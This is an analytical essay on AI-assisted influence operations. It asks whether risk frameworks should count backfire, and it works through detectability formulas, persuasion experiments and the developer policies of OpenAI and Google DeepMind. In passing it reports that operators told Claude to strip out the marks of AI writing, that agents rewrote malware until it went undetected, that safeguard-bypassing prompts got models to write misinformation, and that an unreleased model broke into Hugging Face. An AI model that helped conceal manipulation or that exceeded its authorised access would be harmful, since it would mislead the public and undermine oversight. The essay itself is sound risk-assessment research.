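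States have used the same trick. According to a 2018 American indictment, Russian operators posing as a Muslim group promoted a rally for Hillary Clinton in July 2016 and recruited an American to hold a sign that falsely quoted her as praising sharia law. In October 2020, Iranian operators posing as the Proud Boys, a far-right group, sent registered Democrats threatening emails telling them to vote for Trump. American intelligence agencies later concluded that Iran had been trying to damage Trump's chances. US officials publicly blamed Iran about a day after the emails became known, which gave voters little time to blame Trump's real supporters.

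Provocation can also happen offline. The Soufan Center describes how Russian intelligence services used hired amateurs to paint antisemitic graffiti around Paris in 2023. Thousands of automated accounts then spread pictures of it to inflame tensions between communities. The intended audience included people who found the graffiti frightening or disgusting, so a poll asking whether it had made Parisians more antisemitic would not have shown whether the operation worked.

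These cases show what the operators did, and often what they intended, but not how people's opinions changed. Experiments on protest suggest that posing as an extremist supporter could damage a cause. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) found that people who learned about extreme protest tactics became less supportive of the movement behind them. But Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found that a radical group can increase support for a moderate group in the same movement, because the moderates look more reasonable by comparison. A fake extremist could therefore help the cause the operators meant to damage, especially if real supporters quickly distance themselves.

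### What audiences and defenders learn

Failed operations can also do some good, because people who have seen a trick once may recognise it the next time. The best support for this idea comes from inoculation research. Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and colleagues (2022) made short videos explaining manipulation techniques such as scapegoating and emotionally loaded language. They ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, and within a day viewers were on average about 5% better at recognising the techniques.

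Researchers disagree about whether inoculation teaches people to tell true from false or only makes them more doubtful. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) reanalysed experiments with inoculation games and found that players mostly became more likely to call any news item false. Almog Simchon, van der Linden and colleagues (2025) pooled many more experiments and found that inoculation did improve people's ability to tell reliable information from unreliable, without a general shift towards disbelief. Several of these researchers also develop inoculation methods, but their analysis is the better evidence because it covers so many more experiments.

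However, a failed operation prepares people for later manipulation much less well than a video made for that purpose. The video names the technique and explains why it misleads. Someone who scrolls past a fake post learns nothing unless she notices that it is fake, and if she notices only because of a garbled sentence, she learns to look for garbled sentences, which a better language model won't write. She may then trust the next operation's posts more because they are fluent, and distrust a real neighbour who writes badly.

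Investigators probably learn more than the public does. The Chinese operators behind the data centre posts gave ChatGPT a work report on how they planned to avoid detection on Facebook. OpenAI published a summary that other companies can learn from, even though almost nobody had seen the posts. But companies can get some of that benefit by sharing account names and technical details privately, whereas the risk to genuine opponents comes mainly from public exposure.

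Secrecy also does harm, because the public can't judge a threat it never hears about, and rumours may be worse than a careful report. A public report can limit the damage by saying how few people an operation reached and that many real people hold the same view. OpenAI's report included both points. Researchers could test whether readers remember those qualifications by showing people the report with or without them, then asking what they think of residents who oppose a data centre.

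## Counting self-defeating misuse in a threat model

An operation that persuades nobody can still harm the public, and one that backfires can leave the attacker worse off than if they had done nothing. Anyone who builds a threat model has to decide how to count these outcomes. Most current models cannot represent backfire, because they estimate how likely an attack is to succeed and how much harm it would do if it did, and neither number can be negative.

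### How current models treat influence

Companies that build the most advanced AI models can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way of complying with the EU's AI Act. Every signatory has to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, which the code defines as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. The code singles out long conversations and influence that people "cannot reasonably detect", so low detectability already counts as making manipulation more dangerous.

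A company that signs the code writes scenarios for each risk, tests its model, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. Possible sources of risk include the number of people who use the model and the number, skills and motives of potential attackers. The estimate can be a single word, such as "moderate", or a range of probabilities with a range of costs in euros. Companies choose their own methods, so they could account for manipulation that backfires. But the code's definition of manipulation and its rules for estimating risk do not mention attempts that move people away from the manipulator's goal.

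The code also covers only risks that come specifically from the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting had assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of this part of the code. Crude manipulation seldom needs an advanced model, so a signatory's estimate may leave out much of the misuse that is most likely to backfire.

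Other frameworks differ in what they count as influence. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, defines the risk partly by its aim, "to manipulate political processes, public opinion and behavior". An operation that backfires still fits that definition. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) instead looks at the result, comparing a voter's opinion before and after a conversation and checking any change against the direction the AI model was pushing. If the test records only success, it doesn't distinguish a voter who moves the other way from one who doesn't move.

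Anthropic describes uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, and looks for it in an operation's speed, scale and depth. It introduces this approach for cyberattacks, but rates influence operations by how far their content spread. Speed, scale and depth could all increase in a campaign even if its readers turn against it. For example, a contractor who publishes ten times as many posts in half the time has gained speed and scale, whatever readers think of the posts.

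*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, in which a voter must first receive a message and then accept it. In the paper's first experiment, with 5,198 people, a conversation with a chatbot about college fees for illegal immigrants was about as persuasive as a three-minute video of a teacher. Each raised support for lower fees by about 13 percentage points at first and by about 5 points five weeks later. Some of the same researchers later ran the comparison of chatbots and advertisements described earlier.

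The researchers then estimated what a real campaign would pay for each extra supporter. An online advertisement cost about five cents per view. Twelve experts estimated how much of the video's effect would survive outside a survey, where people can ignore it. Their median estimate was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%. At that rate, a campaign would gain one supporter per 2,000 views, for $100. The researchers also bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk with the chatbot, and each conversation cost $3.68. They assumed that the chatbot's whole 5-point effect would survive, so a campaign would gain one supporter per 20 conversations, for about $74. Paying people to talk with the chatbot reduced this to about $50.

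These assumptions favour the chatbot, as the researchers partly acknowledge. At the experts' median estimate, the advertisement would cost only about $7 per supporter. The chatbot also reaches few people. When Chen and colleagues offered people a dollar to talk to it, 73 of the 8,253 users who saw the offer sent at least two messages. They concluded in 2025 that chatbots did not yet pose a much greater threat of mass persuasion than existing methods, mainly because of this limited reach.

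The 5-point figure is the difference in support between people who talked with the chatbot and people who watched an unrelated video, so any backfire is already subtracted from it. The chatbot might have won over five people in every hundred and lost none, or won over nine and lost four. The framework gives the same cost per supporter in both cases.

Models of cyberattacks help explain why a separate term for backfire is missing. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a general approach in which an analyst chooses an actor, a target and a scenario, then estimates the numbers that determine the risk. AI can help the actor by adding to its abilities, letting it do more of the same work, or making new kinds of attack possible. An analyst can reasonably count a failed break-in as zero because it usually leaves the target roughly as it was, though perhaps more alert,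 but a failed manipulative message can leave its target more firmly opposed than before.

The choice of scenarios can also exclude backfire before any risk is calculated. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) keeps only scenarios in which the researchers expect AI to give the attacker more than negligible help. That rule is sensible for break-ins, but for influence operations it would drop every scenario in which AI makes the attacker less persuasive.

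None of these frameworks has a separate term for backfire or uses the formula below, which is an illustration with invented numbers.

### A formula that can fall below zero

Suppose that the contractor in the coastal town shows a post to one resident. With probability d, its detectability, she recognises the post as manipulation. If she doesn't, she moves some distance towards the contractor's goal. If she does, she moves some distance away. On average:

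Net effect per person = (1 − d) × gain if unnoticed − d × loss if noticed

If the gain is 1 point on a 100-point scale of opinion and the loss is 0.8 points, this becomes

(1 − d) × 1 − d × 0.8 = 1 − 1.8d

When 70% of readers notice the manipulation (d = 0.7), the contractor loses 0.26 points per reader. When 30% notice it (d = 0.3), the contractor gains 0.46 points per reader. The contractor breaks even when d is about 0.56 (1 ÷ 1.8). This break-even point is higher if the readers who notice move away by less. If they move away by only a quarter of a point, the campaign fails only when more than 80% of readers notice.

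Volume multiplies the result but does not set its sign. At d = 0.7, a thousand readers cost the contractor 260 points in total and ten thousand cost it 2,600. The exception is when repetition itself makes people notice. Suppose each post gives a reader a 15% chance of recognising the campaign, independently of the others. After five posts, the chance that she has recognised it is

1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.56

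This is almost exactly the break-even point. If the gain and loss stay the same no matter how many posts she reads, the contractor would have done better to stop after one. In practice, repetition may make a claim more persuasive. A language model can also word each post differently, which removes one of the clues that exposed the contractor in the original example.

The formula gives a backfire only if the loss is positive, and this is its weakest assumption. In the next table, the gain stays at 1 point and only the effect on people who notice changes.

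| People who notice the manipulation | Net effect at d = 0.3 | Net effect at d = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Move 0.8 points away | +0.46 | −0.26 |
| Do not move | +0.70 | +0.30 |
| Move half a point towards the goal | +0.85 | +0.65 |
| Move as far as everyone else | +1.00 | +1.00 |

Only the first row can go below zero. The experiments described earlier offer some support for it. In one game, people who expected a contestant to show the strongest evidence moved against one who showed weak evidence. But the experiments also support the last row. People who recognised a chatbot's political bias were influenced no less than those who didn't, and Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it called itself an AI or a human. Noticing that a machine is talking is different from noticing a lie, so the loss probably depends on what people notice as well as how many notice it.

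Few people have tried to measure d for a real operation. A researcher would have to show people real posts from an operation, mixed with ordinary ones, and ask which were manipulative. Even that would overstate detection, because people look harder for manipulation when they are asked about it.

### A separate account of harm to the public

The formula measures the attacker's progress. Harm to the public needs its own term because it includes damage done even when nobody changes their mind, such as wrongful suspicion of real opponents. This harm can rise as the attacker's progress falls. If more residents notice the fake accounts, the contractor persuades fewer of them, but more of them may start to suspect their neighbours.

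Akbulut and colleagues consider an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning harmful even when it fails, and call this process harm. They call any damage from the resulting change in beliefs or behaviour outcome harm. They point out that the EU's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative techniques only when these cause significant harm or are likely to. Under such a rule, a failed attempt may not count. Process harm still does not cover all harm to the public, because a real opponent of the plant may stop posting without having read any of the contractor's messages.

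The public does not necessarily benefit when manipulation backfires on the attacker. Residents who support the desalination plant out of anger at the contractor have moved away from a false claim about poison, but they may also have stopped listening to people with a fair point about the discharge pipe. A vote changed by that anger is no better informed than one changed by the contractor's lies. An analyst who subtracts backfire from the harm to the public is therefore assuming a benefit that nobody has shown.

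Adding the two accounts together would require a common unit for changes in opinion and loss of trust between neighbours. No study provides one, so it is better to report the accounts side by side.

### What an average hides

An average change of zero can mean that a campaign did nothing, divided the town or calmed it down. Suppose half the town supports the plant, with an average rating of 60, and half opposes it, with an average of 40. If a campaign moves the supporters up 4 points to 64 and the opponents down 4 points to 36, the town's average is still 50, but the gap between the two sides grows from 20 points to 28. If the campaign instead moves each side 4 points towards the other, the average is also 50, but the gap shrinks to 12.

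Russian television had a milder version of the first effect in Ukraine, where pro-Russian voters and their opponents ended up further apart. Some operators want this division. Hanhijärvi (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation*, lists eroding trust in democratic institutions abroad among Russia's aims. For an operator with that aim, angrier opponents can be part of the success.

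Averages can also mislead when the attacker wants votes. Suppose that 100 residents see the contractor's posts. The 70 who notice the manipulation already support the plant firmly, and their ratings rise from 80 to 80.8. The 30 who don't notice are undecided, and their ratings fall from 50.5 to 49.5. The average has moved 0.26 points against the contractor, as in the formula. Yet none of the 70 will vote differently, while all 30 have crossed the midpoint, so the contractor may have won 30 votes.

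This example matters in practice because the people most likely to notice a campaign may well be those who follow the issue closely and have already made up their minds. Anyone using the formula should therefore apply it separately to committed and undecided people before adding the results.

### Leaving backfire out

One reason to ignore backfire is that attackers learn. Suppose an operator tries ten messages, half of which lose 0.26 points per reader while the other half gain 0.46, for an average gain of 0.10. If the operator can tell which messages work and drops the others, the average gain rises to 0.46. A threat model based on the first campaign would underestimate the second by more than three-quarters.

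Some operators are clearly trying to improve. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports on leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company. According to the researchers who received them, GoLaxy uses AI to produce content that "feels authentic, adapts in real-time and avoids detection". The documents show what GoLaxy is trying to do, but they don't prove that its content persuades people. Anthropic also found influence operators who gave their AI agents lists of banned words and told Claude to remove the usual marks of AI writing.

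Learning depends on feedback, however, and influence operators get much worse feedback than hackers. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security software detected its malware and rewrote the malware until it didn't. An influence operator can't similarly test whether a post has changed someone's mind. A company in Istanbul used Claude to build a platform for manipulating elections, aimed mainly at Malaysia, with about a thousand fake accounts on X. Its dashboards tracked likes and views, but the operators could also set how many artificial views each target should receive. One request was for a million on the Malaysian prime minister's account. Operators who rely on such numbers may get better at collecting views without getting better at persuading people.

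Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) write in *Cheap Tricks* that researchers had expected AI to make influence operations better and more sophisticated, but the clearest change so far is that operators produce more, faster. This suggests that many operators either can't tell that their work is poor or have no reason to care. A rich operator could do better by paying for survey experiments like those researchers run. The argument from learning is therefore strong for well-funded, patient operators but much weaker for contractors whose clients pay by the view.

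A second reason to leave backfire out is caution. The European Commission's code gives the precautionary principle an important role where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment, as is the case with influence operations. An analyst who wrongly assumes that attacks will backfire may leave the public unprepared for one that works, while one who wrongly assumes that they won't wastes some effort. When a successful operation could change the result of an election, it is reasonable to risk the wasted effort.

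But leaving the term out is also a guess, because it sets the loss at zero, as if noticing manipulation never changed anyone's position. There is too little data to support that value either. Overestimating a threat also does harm, such as the false accusations against people who oppose data centres.

Leaving backfire out of a threat model can lead analysts to underestimate risk. Some operators pose as extremists to repel people from a cause, and others try to anger their opponents. These operations look harmless in a model where messages either persuade people or do nothing. An analyst planning for the worst case therefore needs a model in which messages can also drive people away.

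### Subtracting it

The argument for subtracting backfires from a risk estimate is that companies and governments use these estimates to decide which dangers to work on with limited money and staff. If an estimate for influence operations counts successes but ignores reversals, it will be too high and will draw attention away from other dangers. Leaving backfires out because they are uncertain would bias the estimate, since analysts already include gains that are uncertain too. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) notes that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains unclear whether those campaigns influence public opinion.

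Subtraction also allows uplift to be negative. Suppose that without AI the contractor reaches 1,000 residents with careful posts, at d = 0.3, and gains 460 points of opinion in total. With AI it reaches 10,000 residents with careless posts, at d = 0.7, and loses 2,600 points. AI has increased the contractor's reach tenfold but left it 3,060 points worse off. An analyst who does not allow negative results would record the increase in reach and miss the loss of opinion.

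Rare but severe outcomes are the main difficulty. Suppose that in 99 of 100 separate elections, an influence operation loses the attacker's side 0.26 points, which would rarely change who wins. In the last, it gains 3 points in a race decided by one. The average is a loss of about 0.23 points per election, so influence operations appear to hurt the people who run them. But the attacker has still put the wrong candidate in office once, and the 99 small failures elsewhere don't reverse that result. Subtracting losses from gains makes sense within a single audience whose opinions count towards the same decision, but much less sense across separate decisions.

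An analyst who subtracts the people lost to backfire can also count them twice. The 5-point effect in Chen and colleagues' framework already accounts for anyone the chatbot turned against the policy. If it won over nine people in a hundred and lost four, subtracting those four again would cut the effect to one point and raise the estimated cost per supporter from $74 to $368. An extra deduction is justified only for reactions that the experiment could not include, such as anger after a newspaper exposes the operation.

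The size of the deduction is also hard to set. If half the readers notice the manipulation, the formula gives a gain of 0.5 points when the loss is zero, nothing when the loss is 1 point, and a loss of 0.1 points when it is 1.2. Nobody knows which of these losses is closest to that of a typical operation. Careless operations are probably overrepresented among the published cases, so a deduction based on those cases would be too large from the start, and would become more so as operators improved. An analyst could reduce it every year to allow for this, but the rate would be another guess.

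### Recording it by type of actor

Analysts can also record backfire without combining it into a single total. Other fields already sort threats by actor. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses a scale that runs from OC1, the attempts of amateur hackers, to OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Similarly, the European Commission's code requires companies testing a model to get at least as much out of it as the attackers in their scenarios could.

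For influence, the type of actor matters for a further reason. It affects what the actor wants, and therefore what counts as backfire. A record might start like this:

| Actor | Usual aim | What would count as backfire | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government addressing its own citizens | Obedience, with or without belief | Citizens become more willing to protest | In one experiment, crude Chinese propaganda lowered both opinions of the government and willingness to protest |
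| State broadcaster with viewers abroad | Votes for friendly parties | Votes for their opponents | In part of Ukraine, Russian television won votes overall, while hostile viewers stayed put or moved away |
| Covert foreign operation | Agreement in some cases, anger or distrust in others | Depends on an aim that outsiders often don't know | One study found no clear effect of Russian posts in 2016; reports on AI-assisted operations don't measure opinions |
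| Contractor | Payment by a client | Opinion moves away from the client's aim | Mostly counts of posts, views and likes |
| Owner of a chatbot | Users who accept slanted answers | Users reject the view | Hidden slants persuade people in experiments; nobody measured the effect of Grok's South African replies on belief |

This arrangement handles rare, severe outcomes better than subtraction does, because a capable state's success stays in its own row and the failures of a hundred amateurs cannot cancel it out. It also makes learning easier to account for, since an analyst can revise the row for one kind of operator when it improves and leave the others alone. Hanhijärvi finds that operators also differ by state. Those linked to China can use advanced AI tools made domestically, while those linked to Russia rely on tools available on the open market. Her data collection ended in September 2025,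 however, so this finding may be out of date.

The rows may soon overlap. Anthropic reports that a cyberattack's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it, because AI gives individuals abilities that once needed a state's resources. If the same happens with propaganda, a lone activist may soon write as convincingly as an intelligence service. The activist would still lack a television network, so an analyst might do better to sort actors by aim, audience and money than by technical skill.

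Thin data are a bigger problem here than for the other two approaches. Anthropic's report covers nine influence operations, fewer than two for each of the five rows above, and none comes with a survey of its audience. Many cells would have to read "unknown". A company releasing a model also has to decide eventually whether the overall risk is acceptable, and recording results in five separate rows postpones that decision.

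Even so, this is the most defensible of the three approaches for now. Its blank cells accurately show where backfire hasn't been measured, while leaving backfire out and subtracting it both assume a number. A company can still reach a decision by giving most weight to the most capable actor likely to use its model, and by deducting for backfire only where a study with a comparison group has measured it for that kind of actor and audience. Elsewhere, it can show the result with and without a loss from backfire. At d = 0.7, the illustration gives −0.26 and +0.30, so even the direction of the effect is unknown.

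Better data would let an analyst fill in more of the table. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the European Commission's AI Office and the code's signatories met on 17 July 2026 to discuss, among other things, how information on the real-world use of models could support monitoring and risk assessment. Such information can show who is misusing a model and for what. But the missing numbers, d and the loss, concern readers, most of whom see the content on platforms the model's developer doesn't run. Estimating them would take audience surveys like the one suggested earlier for the Rybar tweets, carried out before news of the operation influences the answers.

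## Which AI capabilities look dangerous once backfire is counted

The formula for the coastal town can also show who gains most from AI. A post moves opinion by an average of 1 − 1.8d points per reader, where d is the share of readers who recognize it as manipulation. Suppose AI cuts that share from 70% to 30% for an amateur's posts, and from 20% to 15% for a professional's. The last row of the table shows an amateur with a weaker AI model. All the numbers are invented.

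| Operator | Net effect without AI | Net effect with AI | Uplift | Uplift if negative results count as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur (d falls from 0.7 to 0.3) | −0.26 | +0.46 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Professional (d falls from 0.2 to 0.15) | +0.64 | +0.73 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Amateur with weaker AI (d falls from 0.7 to 0.6) | −0.26 | −0.08 | 0.18 | 0 |

AI helps the amateur eight times as much as the professional. More than a third of the amateur's uplift comes from no longer driving readers away, and an analyst who counts negative results as zero misses that part. Counting backfire therefore lowers the estimated harm from crude operators today, but raises the estimated uplift from AI that makes them less crude.

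Counting negative results as zero also makes it harder to anticipate a problem. With the weaker model, the amateur's posts still backfire, so the analyst records no uplift, even though the amateur has already moved a quarter of the way from −0.26 to +0.46. If the next model pushed d below the break-even point of about 0.56, the amateur would seem to have suddenly become dangerous.

However, only part of the attacker's 0.72 gain is harm to the public. The rise from −0.26 to zero means only that readers stop turning against the message. An analyst should use 0.72 to measure how much AI helps the amateur, and 0.46 to measure how far the amateur can now move the town compared with no campaign.

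The uplift also depends on how strongly people react when they notice manipulation:

Uplift = (gain if unnoticed + loss if noticed) × fall in detectability

If people who notice don't move at all, the uplift is 0.40 for the amateur and 0.05 for the professional. The amateur still gains eight times as much, so the ratio doesn't depend on the loss. It rests on the guess that AI makes a much bigger difference to how easily people detect an amateur's posts than a professional's.

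These figures are also per reader. Suppose there are 90 amateurs and 10 professionals, each with 1,000 readers. AI adds 64,800 points to the amateurs' total effect on opinion and only 900 to the professionals'. For AI to add as much through the professionals, each would need 72 times as many readers as each amateur. Audience sizes can differ that much, as they do among the accounts that posted Rybar's AI-written tweets.

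### What each capability changes

AI can help an operator hide manipulation, persuade the people who don't notice it, or reach more people. Better concealment helps amateurs more than professionals because amateurs' manipulation is easier to notice. Professionals benefit more than amateurs from stronger persuasion, since fewer of their readers have noticed the manipulation.

| Capability | What it mainly changes | Who gains most |
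|---|---|---|
| Volume | Number of posts, and sometimes readers | Operators whose posts already work |
| Fluency in local languages | Detectability | Amateurs and foreigners |
| Factual density | Gain among people who don't notice | Professionals |
| Personalisation | Gain, probably by a little | Unclear |
| Consistent personas | Detectability over repeated contact | Patient operators |
| False institutions | Credibility with journalists, and so reach | Operators with staff and time |
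| Learning from audience response | Potentially everything | Operators who can measure opinion |
| Access to an existing audience | Number of readers | Whoever already has one |

Fluency in local languages has probably helped crude operators more than any other AI capability so far. It got the Iranian operation's invented journalists past editors, and the lack of it exposed the "Svetofor coalition" article. But nobody has measured how much fluency reduces detectability, and developers can't withdraw it because people can already download models that write well. Suppose a free model cuts the amateur's d to 0.35 and a new one cuts it to 0.3. The new model's uplift is 0.72 compared with no AI, but only 0.09 compared with the free model.

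Campaigns that posted in large volumes used to be easier to detect. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, point out that organisers who wanted many posts had to reuse templates, which platforms could easily spot. Language models remove the need for templates, but that doesn't get people to read the posts.

Factual density, the number of checkable claims in a message, can make a skilled operator more persuasive. In the largest chatbot experiments, models told to use facts and evidence moved people about 28% further than models told only to persuade. If the gain in the formula rose by the same proportion, from 1 to 1.28, the professional using AI would get another 0.24 points per reader, much more than better concealment would add. The amateur without AI would get only another 0.08 points, and the amateur's posts would still backfire.

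But asking for facts doesn't help every model. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues found that it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose slightly, from 16.4 to 18.2. Across four models, it made no reliable difference. Restricting this capability would also be hard to justify, because honest users want well-informed answers too.

The evidence on personalisation is mixed. Using personal information about participants made little difference in the largest experiments, but Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sandra Matz and others that found a clearer benefit from matching messages to a reader's psychological profile. Differences in how the studies personalised messages may explain the disagreement.

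Consistent personas matter when readers meet the same character repeatedly. In the earlier example, each post had a 15% chance of giving the campaign away. If a more consistent character cut that to 5%, only about 23% of readers would have noticed after five posts, and the net effect would be about 0.59 points. The case of the Iranian journalists shows that invented people can keep getting published for more than a year, but it doesn't show how many readers doubted them.

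Fake institutions achieved some of the widest reach in the published cases, though AI may have contributed little to it. The Burke Institute mostly copied other people's articles, and the research centre in Latin America depended on local staff. AI can supply text for a fake institution, but these operators could get text without it.

Learning from audience response could be the most important capability on the list if the operator measures opinions. Researchers made a small chatbot much more persuasive by training another model to pick its replies, but they had surveyed people's opinions before and after the conversations, while most operators have only likes and views. Kunst and colleagues describe systems that can use popular posts to shape later ones, but a system that learns from engagement may learn to provoke people, much as the companion chatbots provoked users into writing back to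 complain.

A campaign that uses AI to write its messages still needs an audience, which it can reach through its supporters. In what Kunst and colleagues call "cyborg propaganda", an organiser sends supporters AI-written messages in each person's writing style, and the supporters post them on their own accounts. Their friends see a message from someone they know and aren't told that a campaign wrote it. The app Act.IL coordinated supporters' posts until 2022. A newer product, LogiVote, writes a different comment for each user and has had clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal.

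Such a campaign could gain readers while becoming harder to detect, which makes it more worrying than another thousand fake accounts. But the paper is a conceptual analysis, based partly on companies' marketing, and doesn't measure whether the messages persuade anyone. A campaign also needs willing supporters, which a tanker firm trying to stop a desalination plant may not have, and the supporters' friends may already agree with them.

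### Coordinated agents and the limits of demand

Judging capabilities one at a time can miss the effect of combining them. Suppose the amateur has 1,000 readers. Reaching 10,000 with the same posts makes the losses ten times as large. Improving the posts enough to cut d to 0.3, without adding readers, produces a gain of 460 points of opinion, and doing both produces 4,600.

This is one reason to worry about AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026), published by a NATO-affiliated research centre in Riga, argues that a group of agents can now run most of a disinformation campaign and adjust it as results come in. Invented characters could also appear to agree with one another, making a fringe opinion look popular. The agents could then use what they learned in one campaign to improve the next.

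There is little evidence that this changes opinions. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia describe a week-long campaign and give figures for its reach and its effect on people's searches, but they don't explain how they measured these, and they don't compare the results with a control group. They also tested how often eight models produced misinformation when given prompts designed to get round their safeguards. The rate ranged from 5.75% for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet to 80% for a model whose safety training had been removed. An operator can find a model that will write misinformation, but these tests don't show whether anyone would believe it.

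Sceptics reply that producing content was never the main limit. In 2023 Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that misinformation was already plentiful and cheap to produce. Most people see little of it, and the minority who want it can already find more than they have time to read. On this view, more or better content makes little difference unless demand or distribution also changes. Most exposed operations had tiny audiences, which fits this argument.

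The sceptics' argument applies best to operators who simply publish more. It applies less well to agents that hold conversations, since later experiments found that conversations with AI can change people's views. But an agent still has to get a stranger to talk to it, and very few Meta users talked to a political chatbot even when researchers offered to pay them. For now, a party, broadcaster or chatbot company that already has an audience probably has more to gain from these capabilities than an unknown operator with a better team of agents.

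### How developers treat persuasion

The largest AI developers disagree about whether persuasion needs a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards. In December 2023, OpenAI listed persuasion as one of four risks it would track in its most advanced models, alongside cyberattacks, models acting autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

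In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list of risks it tracks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion didn't fit these criteria and that many of its risks needed solutions across society. It also left persuasion off a second list of risks that need more research before OpenAI can track them.

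OpenAI instead relies on rules for how its models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and investigations of misuse. One critic told Fortune (2025) that the change was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. A safety researcher outside OpenAI considered the change reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to test before a model is released.

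The decision is easier to defend on severity than on measurability. A rigged vote might do enormous political damage without killing anyone or costing hundreds of billions of dollars, so it could fall outside OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But several studies had already measured persuasion, at least in experiments.

Persuasion returned to an OpenAI framework in 2026 because of new laws. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. One of the four systemic risks it covers is harmful manipulation, which it defines to include influence operations and election interference. For each of the other three risks, OpenAI sets three levels of capability and estimates probability and severity. It sets no levels for manipulation and is still developing a way to assess it because,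 it says, monitoring a model after release may deal with manipulation better than testing it beforehand.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this to cybersecurity concerns rather than persuasion. OpenAI had found that its Astra model might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks, and another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

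Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. A company representative told Axios that Google DeepMind had developed new tests with human participants. The current version of the threshold, in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), applies to a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, if this could reasonably add harm on a severe scale compared with what would happen without generative AI.

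Google calls this threshold exploratory. For models that reach it, Google recommends security against theft, including by insiders and well-resourced criminals, but nothing more costly. It reasons that manipulation does harm more slowly than some other threats and that society can defend itself. In April 2026 it added lower thresholds for some other risks, to catch harm that is significant but not severe, but it did not add one for manipulation.

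Neither company's approach would reliably detect the amateur's improvement. Google's threshold covers people's interactions with a model, so it doesn't clearly apply to a contractor who uses the model to write posts. Akbulut and colleagues didn't test that use. OpenAI's monitoring could catch the contractor, but not one who runs a free model on a private computer. It also wouldn't show whether readers believed the posts. A net gain of 0.46 points per reader is far from severe harm unless the audience is very large. A lower threshold for manipulation would let a developer record the improvement without treating it as a catastrophe.

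### What evaluations should measure

To find out whether a model makes manipulation more effective, evaluators have to measure how people respond and record changes in both directions. The costs below are rough estimates based on $5 per participant and enough participants for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual significance level. They exclude staff time.

Propensity is the cheapest thing to measure. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, by FAR.AI, found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to persuade people on extreme topics such as radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro accepted almost any persuasion request. A test with a few thousand automated conversations might cost hundreds of dollars in computing, and checking the results by hand would add to this. Akbulut and colleagues collected 5,401 human ratings to check their automated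 judge. They also found more manipulative tactics in conversations with simulated users than with real ones, so a fully automated test may exaggerate the problem.

A model's willingness to persuade doesn't show how persuasive it is. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, all four chatbots accepted every persuasion task, but their effects on support for lower college fees ranged from 18.8 to 22.4 percentage points. Evaluators also have to measure how well a model persuades, which costs more because the differences are small. In the Google DeepMind policy experiments, telling the chatbot to manipulate people raised the share of opponents who changed sides by only 3 percentage points. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 4,350 opponents in each group and cost about $43,500.

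A third group of the same size that saw no message would add almost $22,000 to the cost, but it would let researchers distinguish a weak message from one that backfires. Besides reporting how many people changed sides, they should report how far people moved in each direction. This costs nothing extra if they already have ratings from before and after the message.

Researchers can measure how many people notice the manipulation by adding just a question or two after people give their opinions. Measuring the loss among those who notice is harder, because they may differ from everyone else in other ways. Researchers could tell a random group that the message is manipulative and compare them with people who see no message. If changes in opinion have a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting a loss of 0.8 points would take about 5,500 people per group and cost about $55,000. Even then, being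 told that a message is manipulative may not feel the same as noticing it oneself.

Researchers can also easily ask about anger, but they should ask separately about the message, its sender and the issue. Otherwise they can't distinguish backlash against the sender from a change of view. They also need answers from people who quit, who may be the angriest.

Participants should therefore be free to leave without losing their pay, and researchers should analyze the results for everyone who started. If 40% leave before the message can affect them, the average effect is 60% of what it would have been had they stayed. Detecting it takes nearly three times as many people (1 ÷ 0.6² ≈ 2.8), which would raise the cost of the $43,500 comparison to about $121,000.

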